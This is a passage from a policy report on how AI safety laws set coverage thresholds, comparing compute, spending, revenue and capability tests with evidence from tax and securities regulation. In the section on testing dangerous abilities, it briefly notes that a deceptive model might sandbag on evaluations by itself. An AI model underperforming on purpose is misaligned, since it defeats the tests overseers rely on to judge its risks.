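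Developers can also build on other people's models. They may train a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation) or adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning typically takes under 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). By 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini, which was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

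In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball raised a different objection, about incentives. Banks generally want to grow, so a bank that stays small to avoid supervision gives up something valuable. Developers already want to use less compute because it is expensive, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to find methods that need less. Heim and Koessler count this as ordinary progress and not evasion, since with any given method, less compute still means less ability. They are right about a developer planning next month's run, who cannot get under the threshold without giving up ability. Over several years, though, better methods let the same developer keep the ability and save money, so the threshold becomes easier to avoid, as Ball argues.

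A threshold could account for better methods by counting "effective compute". If a new technique gives a model the performance that would once have taken four times as many operations, each operation counts as four. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use this measure. Researchers have not agreed on which kind of performance to compare, and nobody can calculate the figure until the model exists.

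### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think the law should pick out companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

They compare two kinds of American regulation. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's internal processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so much bank regulation applies to the whole firm and varies with its size. They consider AI developers more like banks, because rules about individual models would miss risks that come from how the company operates. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice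 an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, none of which would cross a compute threshold alone.

These examples are persuasive about what the duties should cover, but less so about what should trigger them, because a law can use a model's compute to identify a company and then regulate the whole company. SB 53 partly does this, for instance when it makes large developers report on risks from their internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of design as a sensible intermediate step.

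Their case for spending as the trigger depends more on how hard it is to define training compute. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the operations lost when a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the compute a model uses to write training data for its successor, and the compute used by a model that goes on learning after release. In the hardest case, a developer uses a regulated model to discover a better design, then uses that design to train an equally capable model far below the threshold. A legislature could settle all these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers could exploit the details.

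Spending has similar problems. The sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad, human-like abilities. A large technology company would have to decide which salaries and chips belong to that work and which to its advertising systems, and outsiders could not check the split from its published accounts. These choices matter mainly near the threshold, though. A company that spends $5 billion a year is covered however it sorts its payroll, so a spending threshold works best when the companies that matter are far above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the models, which would make it easier for generalist legislators to keep up.

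They raise and address two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that the attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers with much smaller budgets. In that case, they write, rules for the leading companies would still be necessary but not enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

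Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can already build influential and potentially risky models. Such measures can also cover giant firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based only on AI spending would exclude those firms, but future developers like DeepSeek might still fall below it.

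### The case for revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) prefers a revenue threshold. It invests in technology start-ups, and exempting companies until they have large sales would save money for the firms it partly owns. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, which a16z published, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) are open about wanting to protect what they call "Little Tech". Their argument still deserves consideration, but a16z's financial interest explains why they ask who can afford to comply and say little about which models are dangerous.

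Appenzeller and Perault make a convincing case that training cost is a flawed measure. Suppose one company spends $40 million on a base model and another spends $10 million adapting it. The second company's model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the rule counts the base model. Their real example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's models on reasoning examples from its own model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, that the research behind the examples cost millions, and that the total is closer to $1 billion if all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research is included.

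Prices add more uncertainty. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. The 50,000-chip run in this report's first section would take 108 million chip-hours and cost about $194 million at that price, or roughly $140 million per 10^26 operations. The difference comes mainly from how fully the chips are used. A cost threshold can therefore treat a wasteful developer more strictly than an efficient one with the same model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for standard counting rules, partly to limit gaming and partly to keep safety spending from pushing companies over a threshold. Such rules would help, but a cost threshold would still depend on counting rules far more than a revenue threshold does.

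Appenzeller and Perault are less convincing about compute. They recall that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that almost every useful model now exceeds this. But that threshold was very low and measured something other than compute. Their better point is that start-ups raise large sums to train models as big as their rivals', so a training run that uses a lot of compute does not prove that a company has a legal department.

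Revenue is easy to verify and hard to fake, since auditors check it and companies usually want investors to see a high figure. It is also a fairly good measure of who can pay for lawyers and outside reviews. But a developer can train a dangerous model, and use it internally or have it stolen, before it earns any revenue. Appenzeller and Perault reject a proposed $5 million threshold in Colorado as too low and think a proposed $100 billion threshold in Texas would probably separate start-ups from larger companies. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had revenue anywhere near $100 billion in 2025, so the Texas threshold would have exempted two of the leading developers of frontier models.

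The number of users has the same weakness in a stronger form. A user threshold works in the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, because the harms the Act addresses grow with the audience. For AI, the number of users is some guide to the risk of accidents and dependence, but nobody knows it until after release, and a developer that lets people download its model may never know it.

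### Testing for dangerous abilities

Since the concern is what a model can do, it seems natural to measure that directly. Testers mainly use benchmarks and red-teaming. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that allow comparisons between models. In red-teaming, people with relevant expertise probe one model more freely for a particular ability or behaviour. To test for hacking ability, for example, a tester might give the model a set of programs with known flaws and count how many it breaks into. The result is a success rate under particular conditions, and a law or company policy would have to say what rate is too high.

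That rate is noisy. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent, the test has 40 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 45 percent. The model will still score 50 percent or more nearly a third of the time. With 400 tasks, that happens less than 3 percent of the time. But somebody has to write and check ten times as many tasks, and realistic ones in biology or cybersecurity require experts who are scarce.

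Adding tasks to a test does not help if the tester gets poor work out of the model. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a request can change the answer a lot. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that nobody has yet found the best way to use it, so a test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Developers might also choose easy tests or have the model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A deceptive model might sandbag by itself.

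Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a company's duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies on these same companies for much of what it knows about the dangers. The best remedy is to base the duty to test on something else, such as compute or spending, so that a developer cannot avoid the law by staying ignorant. This seems a stronger reason for a first filter than saving money on tests.

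Capability tests also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. For this reason *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which is about how governments could pause AI development, rejects them as the main threshold and uses compute instead. Compute at least tends to rise with abilities that have no test yet.

Timing is also a problem, because forecasts of what an untrained model will be able to do are still unreliable. Duties about training data or security during training would come too late if they depended on a test of the finished model. By then thieves may have copied the model, or the developer's own staff may have used it for months.

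A legal trigger based on test results also needs a tester whose results count. Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR and Apollo Research, two of the main non-profit testers, had about 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 employees respectively. Developers gave outside testers access voluntarily and negotiated the terms, so a tester that wanted access to the next model had a reason to soften its findings. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to obtain independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

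Governments can do the testing instead, as under the June 2026 executive order. That removes the developer's influence over the result but loses the certainty of a published number. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to define frontier models by their dangerous abilities. According to Brundage and colleagues, the American centre has substantially fewer resources than its British counterpart, so it would need to grow before it could apply such a definition to every new model.

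### What "and" and "or" do to coverage

Each measure fails in different cases, so several laws combine them. Whether a law joins the conditions with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. Here are four hypothetical developers under a law with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
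| Established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | Exempt | Covered |
| Supermarket chain with a small in-house model | 10^22 | $50 billion | Exempt | Covered |
| Laboratory with a dangerous biology model | 10^24 | $5 million | Exempt | Exempt |

A law covers fewer companies if they must meet two thresholds rather than either one. California's lawmakers required both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold in SB 53 to spare start-ups its expensive duties. In 2024, the sponsors of SB 1047 similarly added a minimum of $100 million in compute costs to their threshold of 10^26 operations, because critics had warned that cheaper computing would soon bring ordinary models over the line. If meeting either threshold were enough, a measure as general as revenue would bring in companies such as supermarkets.

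Suppose two measures each catch 90 percent of dangerous developers and 10 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. A law that covers only developers over both thresholds catches 81 percent of the dangerous developers and 1 percent of the harmless ones. A law that covers developers over either threshold catches 99 percent of the dangerous developers and 19 percent of the harmless ones. In practice, compute, cost and revenue all rise with a developer's size, so they tend to misclassify the same developers, and combining them changes the results less than in this example. Capability tests misclassify different developers, so adding one changes the results more.

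A law is also easier to avoid if it requires both conditions than if either is enough, because a firm can escape by lowering whichever measure is easier to lower instead of having to lower both.

Heim and Koessler and Transformer recommend a two-stage system, in which a model faces restrictions only if it passes the compute threshold and then does badly on the tests. The laboratory in the table would never reach the second stage. Various versions of SB 1047 tried to close this gap by also covering models below the compute threshold whose abilities were similar to those of models above it. Transformer concedes that the clause is "a bit of a fudge". A developer below the threshold would have to test its model to learn whether the clause applied, and the threshold was supposed to make that testing unnecessary.

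Under the EU's law, a provider whose model is above the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which is reasonable because it knows the model best.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, with one for general ability and others for specific dangers. President Biden's 2023 order did this with compute, setting a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold would have covered the laboratory if it had used such data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the lower threshold was a good rule. Specialised biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a low threshold could cover many developers, and data quality matters much more in that field than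 it does for general models.

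## Setting the line and the duties that start there

After choosing a measure, a drafter has to choose a number. Economists start from the rule that a law should cover a firm when the harm this prevents is worth more than the combined cost of the firm's compliance and the regulator's supervision. Small firms often fail this test, because part of the cost is the same for firms of every size, while the harm a firm can do tends to grow with its size. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, bases the economic case for small-business exemptions on this difference.

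### The simple rule

Suppose s is a firm's size. The law should cover the firm if

h × s > F + c × s + a

Here h is the harm prevented per unit of size, F is the fixed part of the compliance cost, c is the part that grows with size, and a is the regulator's cost per firm. Rearranging gives the best threshold:

s* = (F + a) / (h − c)

An invented safety rule for factories cuts the harm a factory does to other people from €20,000 to €8,000 per €1 million of sales, so h is €12,000. Compliance costs the factory €80,000 a year plus €2,000 per million of sales, and inspection costs the state €20,000. The threshold is the fixed cost of €100,000 divided by the net benefit of €10,000 per million of sales, or €10 million of sales. Covering a factory with sales of €4 million would prevent €48,000 of harm at a cost of €108,000.

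The best-known version of this calculation is for value-added tax, where the benefit of covering a firm is revenue. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, weigh the tax collected from a firm against the cost of collecting it. If firms do not change their behaviour, the best threshold is

Z = (δA + C) / ((δ − 1) × τ × v)

A is the tax office's cost per firm, C is the firm's compliance cost, τ is the tax rate, and v is the share of sales that is value added. δ is the value of a euro of public revenue compared with a euro in private hands, and it has to be above 1 for there to be any reason to tax.

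With a tax rate of 20 percent, value added at 40 percent of sales, an administrative cost of €200, a compliance cost of €1,600 and a δ of 1.3, the threshold is €77,500. If δ is 1.2, it rises to €115,000. The threshold therefore depends heavily on δ, which reflects a political judgment about what public money is worth. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, stresses that no optimal threshold is free of value judgments.

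Governments seldom follow the formula. Brashares, Knittel and colleagues (2014), in *Calculating the Optimal Small Business Exemption Threshold for a U.S. Vat*, put the best American threshold at $200,000 of sales for a 10 percent tax. According to Gale, Gelfond and Krupkin (2016), in *Value-Added Taxes and Small Business*, the same model gives $600,000 at a 5 percent rate and $90,000 at 20 percent, because a higher rate makes each firm more worth taxing. Gale and colleagues find no correlation between tax rates and thresholds across the rich countries of the OECD, and they suspect politics is the reason. New Zealand, for example, waives tax on imported parcels when the amount due is small. When it raised the tax rate in 2010, it also raised the waiver from $50 to $60, which kept the cut-off at a parcel value of $400. Creedy points out that a government trying to maximise net revenue would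 have lowered the cut-off.

### When firms respond to the line

The simple rule assumes that firms stay the size they are. In the factory example, suppose each extra €1 million of sales earns an owner €100,000 before compliance costs. An owner who would otherwise sell €11 million would pay €102,000 to comply, so stopping at €10 million leaves the owner €2,000 better off. The factory then does €200,000 of harm a year instead of €88,000, and the state saves only €20,000 on inspection.

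When the line rises, factories that were holding their sales at the old line can grow, and each extra million of sales is worth €80,000 after subtracting the harm. But some larger factories that used to comply will shrink to the new line to escape the rule. If owners' preferred sizes are spread evenly around the threshold, these two effects balance when the line is a little under €9 million, so the best line is lower than the simple rule for setting it suggests.

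Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, works out the general case and finds, surprisingly, that higher compliance costs need not justify a higher threshold. An owner who is just willing to shrink gives up as much profit as the rule would have cost, so the two cancel. That leaves only the change in harm, which can be an increase or a decrease. If compliance had reduced the factory's harm only to €19,000 per million, the owner who shrank from €11 million to €10 million would have cut total harm from €209,000 to €200,000. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they determine which firms shrink. Kaplow shows that the best exemption can even be zero, however expensive the rule is.

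He also warns that exemptions can shift harmful activity to exempt firms. He cites evidence that American air quality suffered when production moved to small new plants that inspectors rarely visited. Small firms may also be harder to deter with fines or lawsuits, since they often have too little money to pay.

Tax studies more often find that firms' responses to a threshold are a reason to set it higher. Raising a VAT line lets a shop that was staying just below it sell more, which harms no one else. Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, show that the result depends on how many firms there are at each size. If the number falls as size increases, which they consider the most plausible case, a higher line may be best. In simulations that allow for responses, Keen and Mintz find best thresholds ranging from about $22,000 to $280,000. Drafters of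 safety rules should be careful with this literature, because a safety threshold exempts activity that the law is trying to make safer.

Kanbur and Keen also distinguish the statutory threshold from the effective threshold, which is the smallest size at which any firm complies. In the factory example, the statutory threshold is €10 million and the effective threshold is about €11 million. A drafter who wants every firm above €11 million to comply should therefore write a lower number into the law.

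### One jump, several steps or a slope

A single threshold that triggers every duty is the easiest rule to write, but it creates the largest jump in compliance costs at the line. Lawmakers can instead start duties in steps, make their cost rise smoothly with size, or give firms time to comply after they cross the threshold.

A hypothetical AI developer has $490 million in annual revenue and is offered a contract worth $20 million a year, of which $4 million would be profit. A full set of safety duties costs $5 million a year, an invented figure. Here is how the contract would affect the developer under each design.

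| Design | Yearly cost before the contract | Extra cost of accepting | Yearly result of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All duties start at $500 million | $0 | $5 million | −$1 million |
| $1 million of duties starts at each of $300, $400, $500, $600 and $700 million | $2 million | $1 million | +$3 million |
| Cost is 1 percent of revenue between $300 million and $800 million | $1.9 million | $0.2 million | +$3.8 million |
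| All duties start two years after crossing $500 million | $0 | $0 for two years, then $5 million | +$4 million for two years, then −$1 million |

Only the single jump makes the developer lose money by accepting straight away. At the same 20 percent profit margin, the jump would hold back any developer that would otherwise have had revenue between $500 million and $525 million. Each of the five steps holds back developers in a $5 million range, which adds up to the same $25 million, so about as many developers hold back. But each gives up much less revenue, and the total lost falls by four-fifths. Under the sliding scale, nobody has a reason to stop at a particular size, though every extra dollar earns slightly less.

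Both designs move some of the burden from larger developers to smaller ones. A developer with $350 million in revenue pays nothing under the single jump and $1 million under the steps, while one with $600 million pays $5 million under the jump and $4 million under the steps. Many small steps can also add up. Kaplow quotes research on Portuguese labour law which found that a gradual accumulation of small costs hurt firms' growth.

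The phase-in helps a fast-growing firm, because by the third year it may be so large that $5 million hardly matters. A firm that expects to stay near the line does best to take the contract for two years and then drop it. France's 2019 PACTE law similarly delayed many duties until a firm had been over the threshold for five calendar years in a row. Five years would be far too long for frontier AI, because a developer might release several generations of models in that time.

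A phase-in can also give a whole industry time to prepare. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have delayed independent audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). Illinois also uses a phase-in, but a much shorter one.

A government can charge fees and taxes on a sliding scale, but a firm either files a report or does not. Kanbur and Keen note that even a tax charged only on income above a threshold makes a firm's costs jump there if every firm that owes tax must do a fixed amount of paperwork. Until Finland raised its VAT threshold to €10,000 in 2016, firms with less than €8,500 in yearly sales did not have to charge the tax, and many stayed just below that figure. Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2019), in *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives*, used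 changes in both the tax and the reporting rules to study why, and concluded that firms were avoiding the compliance costs rather than the tax.

*VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small*, a summary from VATT, the Finnish research institute where the study began, reports that a 2004 scheme reducing the tax for firms just over the line did not reduce the bunching. In 2010 the government let small firms report once a year instead of monthly and made the relief easier to claim, and the bunching clearly fell. The researchers put the average cost of reporting at about €1,600 a year, nearly a fifth of sales for a firm at the threshold. They found no sign that firms were hiding sales or splitting up, so these owners, unlike many of the French employers who declared 49 workers, seem to have actually sold less. VATT's researchers recommended a much higher threshold and automatic tax relief, but the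 easier lesson for a drafter to apply is to simplify the forms.

Different duties are worth imposing at different sizes, which is a better reason for steps than smoothing the jump. Suppose the €100,000 of fixed costs in the factory example consists of €5,000 for registering and reporting accidents and €95,000 for a full inspection regime. If registration prevents a net €2,000 of harm per million of sales and inspections prevent €8,000, the best threshold is €2.5 million for registration and about €11.9 million for inspections. A single threshold of €10 million would be too high for registration and too low for inspections.

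Some duties might not be justified at any size. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises concerns about SB 53's requirement that large developers send the state quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed. The law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. But if nobody at the state reads the summaries, they prevent no harm, and the formula would exempt even the largest developer from writing them.

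### The $75 million line in American securities law

A rule on company accounts provides some of the best evidence of what happens to firms on either side of a threshold. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to check those controls. Companies had to comply from late 2004 if their public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, was at least $75 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the duty for smaller companies, whose managers began reporting in late 2007. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check.

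Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies with a public float just above $75 million with companies just below. Some had adjusted their float to avoid the rule, so he used their float in 2002, before they had a reason to do so. He found that Section 404 roughly doubled audit fees for the companies it covered. It also made their reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had hoped, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

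This fall in value is better evidence of a net cost than the French estimates were. A French works council costs the owner money and benefits the staff, so a drop in profit may be only a transfer between them. Shareholders both pay for better accounts and benefit from them, and share prices should reflect both. But honest accounts at one company also make investors more willing to trust others, and its share price would not reflect that benefit.

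The companies below the line changed too. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared them with similar companies that had less reason to worry about the threshold. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to hold down a share price. Kaplow cites a later study by Holder, Karim and Robin, which found that these companies' financial reporting was worse than that of companies moderately above the line. Investors therefore lost some of the protection the law was meant to give them, and some of the companies grew less.

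Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, looked for bunching at several float thresholds that American regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. From the bunching they inferred that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company about 4 percent of its market value. This estimate depends on how well their model captures the ways a company can lower its float. A company can do so without shrinking its business, for example by buying out some outside shareholders. They also found that these costs explain only a small part of the long fall in the number of listed American companies, which politicians often blame on regulation.

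### Innovation below the French threshold

A threshold can also discourage firms from innovating. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used patent counts to study innovation around the French rule at 50 employees. They needed an incentive to innovate that was unrelated to the rule, so they used growth in firms' export markets, which gives firms a reason to invest in better products. They then tested whether firms just below 50 employees responded to this growth as strongly as other firms.

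A 2019 draft paper, summarised by the American think tank ITIF, used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007 to study regulation that starts at 50 employees. After a 10 percent rise in market size, the chance of innovating was 11 percentage points lower at firms just under the line (45 to 49 employees) than at smaller or larger ones. The explanation is that a successful new product usually requires more staff, which would push the firm over the line. The published version estimates that the regulation works like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduces innovation in the whole economy by a little over 5 percent. It also finds that the regulation mostly discourages small improvements, because an owner with a really big idea expects to grow well past 50 employees anyway, so the cost of crossing the line matters less.

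The headcounts come from tax records, and Askenazy and colleagues showed that employers with close to 50 workers often understate their numbers there. A firm in the study that declared 49 employees may have had 55, and so already been avoiding the duties that supposedly held it back. That makes the measured gap harder to interpret, and the estimate for the whole economy also depends on a model. Still, misreporting alone doesn't obviously explain why these firms respond less to growing markets, so some of the effect is probably real.

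### Market concentration after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to companies of nearly every size, though organisations with fewer than 250 employees get some relief on record-keeping. It therefore gives some idea of how a costly rule affects competition when there is no general exemption for small companies.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after GDPR enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded overall by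 the end of 2018, but the effect persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

The study is evidence that regulation protects big technology companies in the short run and in one important market, though it is often cited as proof of the general claim. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and they probably kept the ones they trusted to comply. Exempting small vendors from the law might not have kept them from being dropped, because websites still responsible for their visitors' data would have preferred suppliers that followed the rules.

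VAT has a similar pattern. Gale and colleagues report that in Australia in 2010–11, 37 percent of businesses were small enough to skip registration, yet 92 percent of all businesses registered. Business customers prefer registered suppliers because they can reclaim the tax those suppliers charge. An exemption from AI safety duties may also be worth less than it looks if banks and hospitals want to see a developer's safety framework before they sign a contract.

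### What compliance costs an AI developer

Estimates of AI compliance costs vary widely because they cover different duties. In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) estimated for the European Commission that a company selling a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, might spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation then calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could face costs of up to €400,000, or 4 percent of its turnover. The CEPS researchers objected that many companies already have such a system.

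In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required frontier AI developers to report on their largest training runs and computing clusters every quarter. It estimated that the paperwork would take all companies together about 5,000 hours a year, and it knew of no more than 15 companies above its thresholds. For 15 companies, that is around 330 hours each, or about $67,000 a year at an assumed $200 an hour.

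Training costs far more than this paperwork. At the rental price and utilisation used earlier in this report, 10^26 operations cost roughly $140 million. The Commerce Department's paperwork would add about 0.05 percent to that, and even the Center for Data Innovation's €400,000 would add only around 0.3 percent. A developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and staff, so the paperwork would be an even smaller share of its total spending. Paperwork on this scale cannot be what stops a start-up from training a frontier model.

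The duties on large developers cost more, since a company must write a safety framework, run the tests it describes and keep records that would stand up to an investigation. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the total. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 (reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis) that the requirements would formalise practices it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the law costs these companies little, and most of the new spending falls on developers that have never built a safety programme.

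Audits may be the most expensive requirement, because few people can do them. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred specialists in independent safety evaluation. If every developer had to hire from that group, the largest companies could outbid everyone else. That is a good reason to require audits only above a high threshold and to phase them in.

Waiting for approval to release a model could be the most costly duty for a newcomer. At $1.80 an hour per chip, renting 50,000 chips costs about $65 million a month. If a regulator takes a month to review a finished model, the developer can use the chips for other work, but it still has to pay for them without income from the new model. An established company can cover that cost with income from its existing products. None of the three state laws currently requires approval before release, but an approval stage would probably burden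 entrants far more than any reporting duty would.

For AI, the benefit side of the formula can be calculated without the developer's revenue. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an audit costs $1 million, it pays for itself by reducing the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in a thousand, or of a $100 billion disaster by one in a hundred thousand. A revenue threshold can be a sensible way to protect companies that cannot afford a duty, but the theory of exemptions gives it little support when the harm comes from the model, because the theory assumes that larger firms do more harm.

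### How SB 53's revenue line rose to $500 million

SB 53 originally had no revenue threshold. The version of 8 July 2025 covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee's July amendments added a requirement that the developer have more than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid placing "undue burdens on smaller startups". The committee took the figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

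By September the bill had changed again, and the committee's second analysis lists the increase in the threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". In the same round, legislators dropped the independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made summaries of internal risk assessments confidential. The $500 million figure thus came from negotiation, and the committee does not support it with an estimate of what a company of that size can afford.

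The revenue figure in the September version narrowed the law, but that version also created a lighter set of duties for frontier developers below the revenue line. Those duties covered some companies that the July amendments would have exempted completely. The examples below show how the law would have treated three hypothetical developers, all with models above 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | Version of 8 July | July committee amendments | September version |
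|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Light duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties, with audits from 2030 | All duties, without audits |

The second tier is the better part of the change because it puts cheap duties, such as incident reporting and a short public report, at a lower line than the expensive ones, as the theory recommends. The weak point is that the final law doesn't require a developer with $300 million in revenue to write down how it manages catastrophic risks. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can almost certainly afford to do that.

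The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the threshold for a different reason. They wrote that the bill should focus on the model's risk rather than the developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. Their argument is sound as far as it goes, and it agrees with what Bommasani and colleagues had told the governor. But their letter also asked for lighter penalties and less reporting. Extending the full duties to small developers would have raised the cost of the bill, which these groups were trying to reduce.

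### Incumbents and entrants

Critics of AI regulation often say that it protects the leading companies. Fixed compliance costs do weigh most on small firms, and the Cato Institute argues that such costs increase market concentration. But the Institute also found that, across American firms, compliance costs as a share of wages rise with size up to about 500 employees and then fall. Exemptions for the smallest firms could explain this pattern, and if so, the medium-sized firms that have just lost their exemptions have the most reason to complain.

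Supporters of thresholds reply that an exemption solves the problem, since it burdens incumbents and spares their challengers. Anthropic's letter makes this argument and adds that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. Anthropic's revenue was far above both versions of the threshold, so it was not asking for an exemption for itself. But it had an interest in rules that required its competitors to do what it was already doing.

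The reply is convincing for a company's early years, when California's light duties cost almost nothing compared with its spending on chips. It is weaker later, because a challenger has to cross the line to become a real competitor, and the costs begin when it does. Whether this matters depends on how fast the company grows. In the earlier example, the single jump held back developers whose revenue would have been between $500 million and $525 million. A developer that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in under four weeks and would be foolish to stop there. The French and Finnish firms that stayed small were mostly growing slowly, if at all, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a successful AI company would do, though it may be a better guide for a specialised developer with steady sales.

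Differences between states' thresholds could hurt entrants more than any single threshold. The Reason Foundation compared SB 53 with two other bills from 2025. New York's RAISE Act, before it was amended, also covered models with training costs of about $100 million, and smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. Michigan's bill ignored compute and covered any company that had spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. A large developer can employ a lawyer for each state, but a start-up would have to pay for advice on every state's law just to find out whether it was covered.

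## How firms avoid a threshold, and rules that stop them

A firm can escape a rule without staying small. It can report a false figure, as many French employers did, split into companies that each fall below the threshold, or change its product. It can also buy a rival and grow so far past the threshold that the new costs hardly matter. A remedy for one of these tactics often does nothing about another. For example, a fine for false reporting has no effect on a group that truthfully reports the sales of two small companies.

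| What the firm does | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows less | Finnish businesses that sold less to stay under the VAT line | Make the duties near the line cheaper |
| Misreports | French employers who declared 49 workers | Compare the figure with records kept for another purpose |
| Splits | Japanese companies after the 1989 consumption tax | Count companies under common control as one |
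| Changes its figures on the measurement date | A bank that shrinks its balance sheet for the last day of the year | Average the figure over the whole period |
| Redesigns the product | Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market | Drop any condition that is cheap to get under |
| Jumps past the line | American banks near $10 billion in assets | Start fewer duties at the same point |

Misreporting is the only avoidance method that is clearly illegal. Firms that use the other methods usually comply with the text of the rule, so heavier penalties won't stop them. The drafter has to change the definition instead.

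### Japanese companies that split

Japan introduced a value-added tax of 3 percent in April 1989. A company normally owes the tax it collects on sales minus the tax it has paid on purchases. To spare small companies from calculating the tax on their purchases, the government let those with sales of up to 500 million yen a year (about $3.3 million) assume that their taxed purchases came to 80 percent of sales, so they owed a flat 0.6 percent of sales.

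This cut taxes for many companies. The average manufacturer's purchases were only about 65 percent of sales, so under the normal method it would owe 1.05 percent of sales, or 10.5 million yen a year on sales of 1 billion yen. If it split into two companies with sales of 500 million yen each, they would owe 6 million yen in total, which would save 4.5 million yen (about $30,000) a year before income tax.

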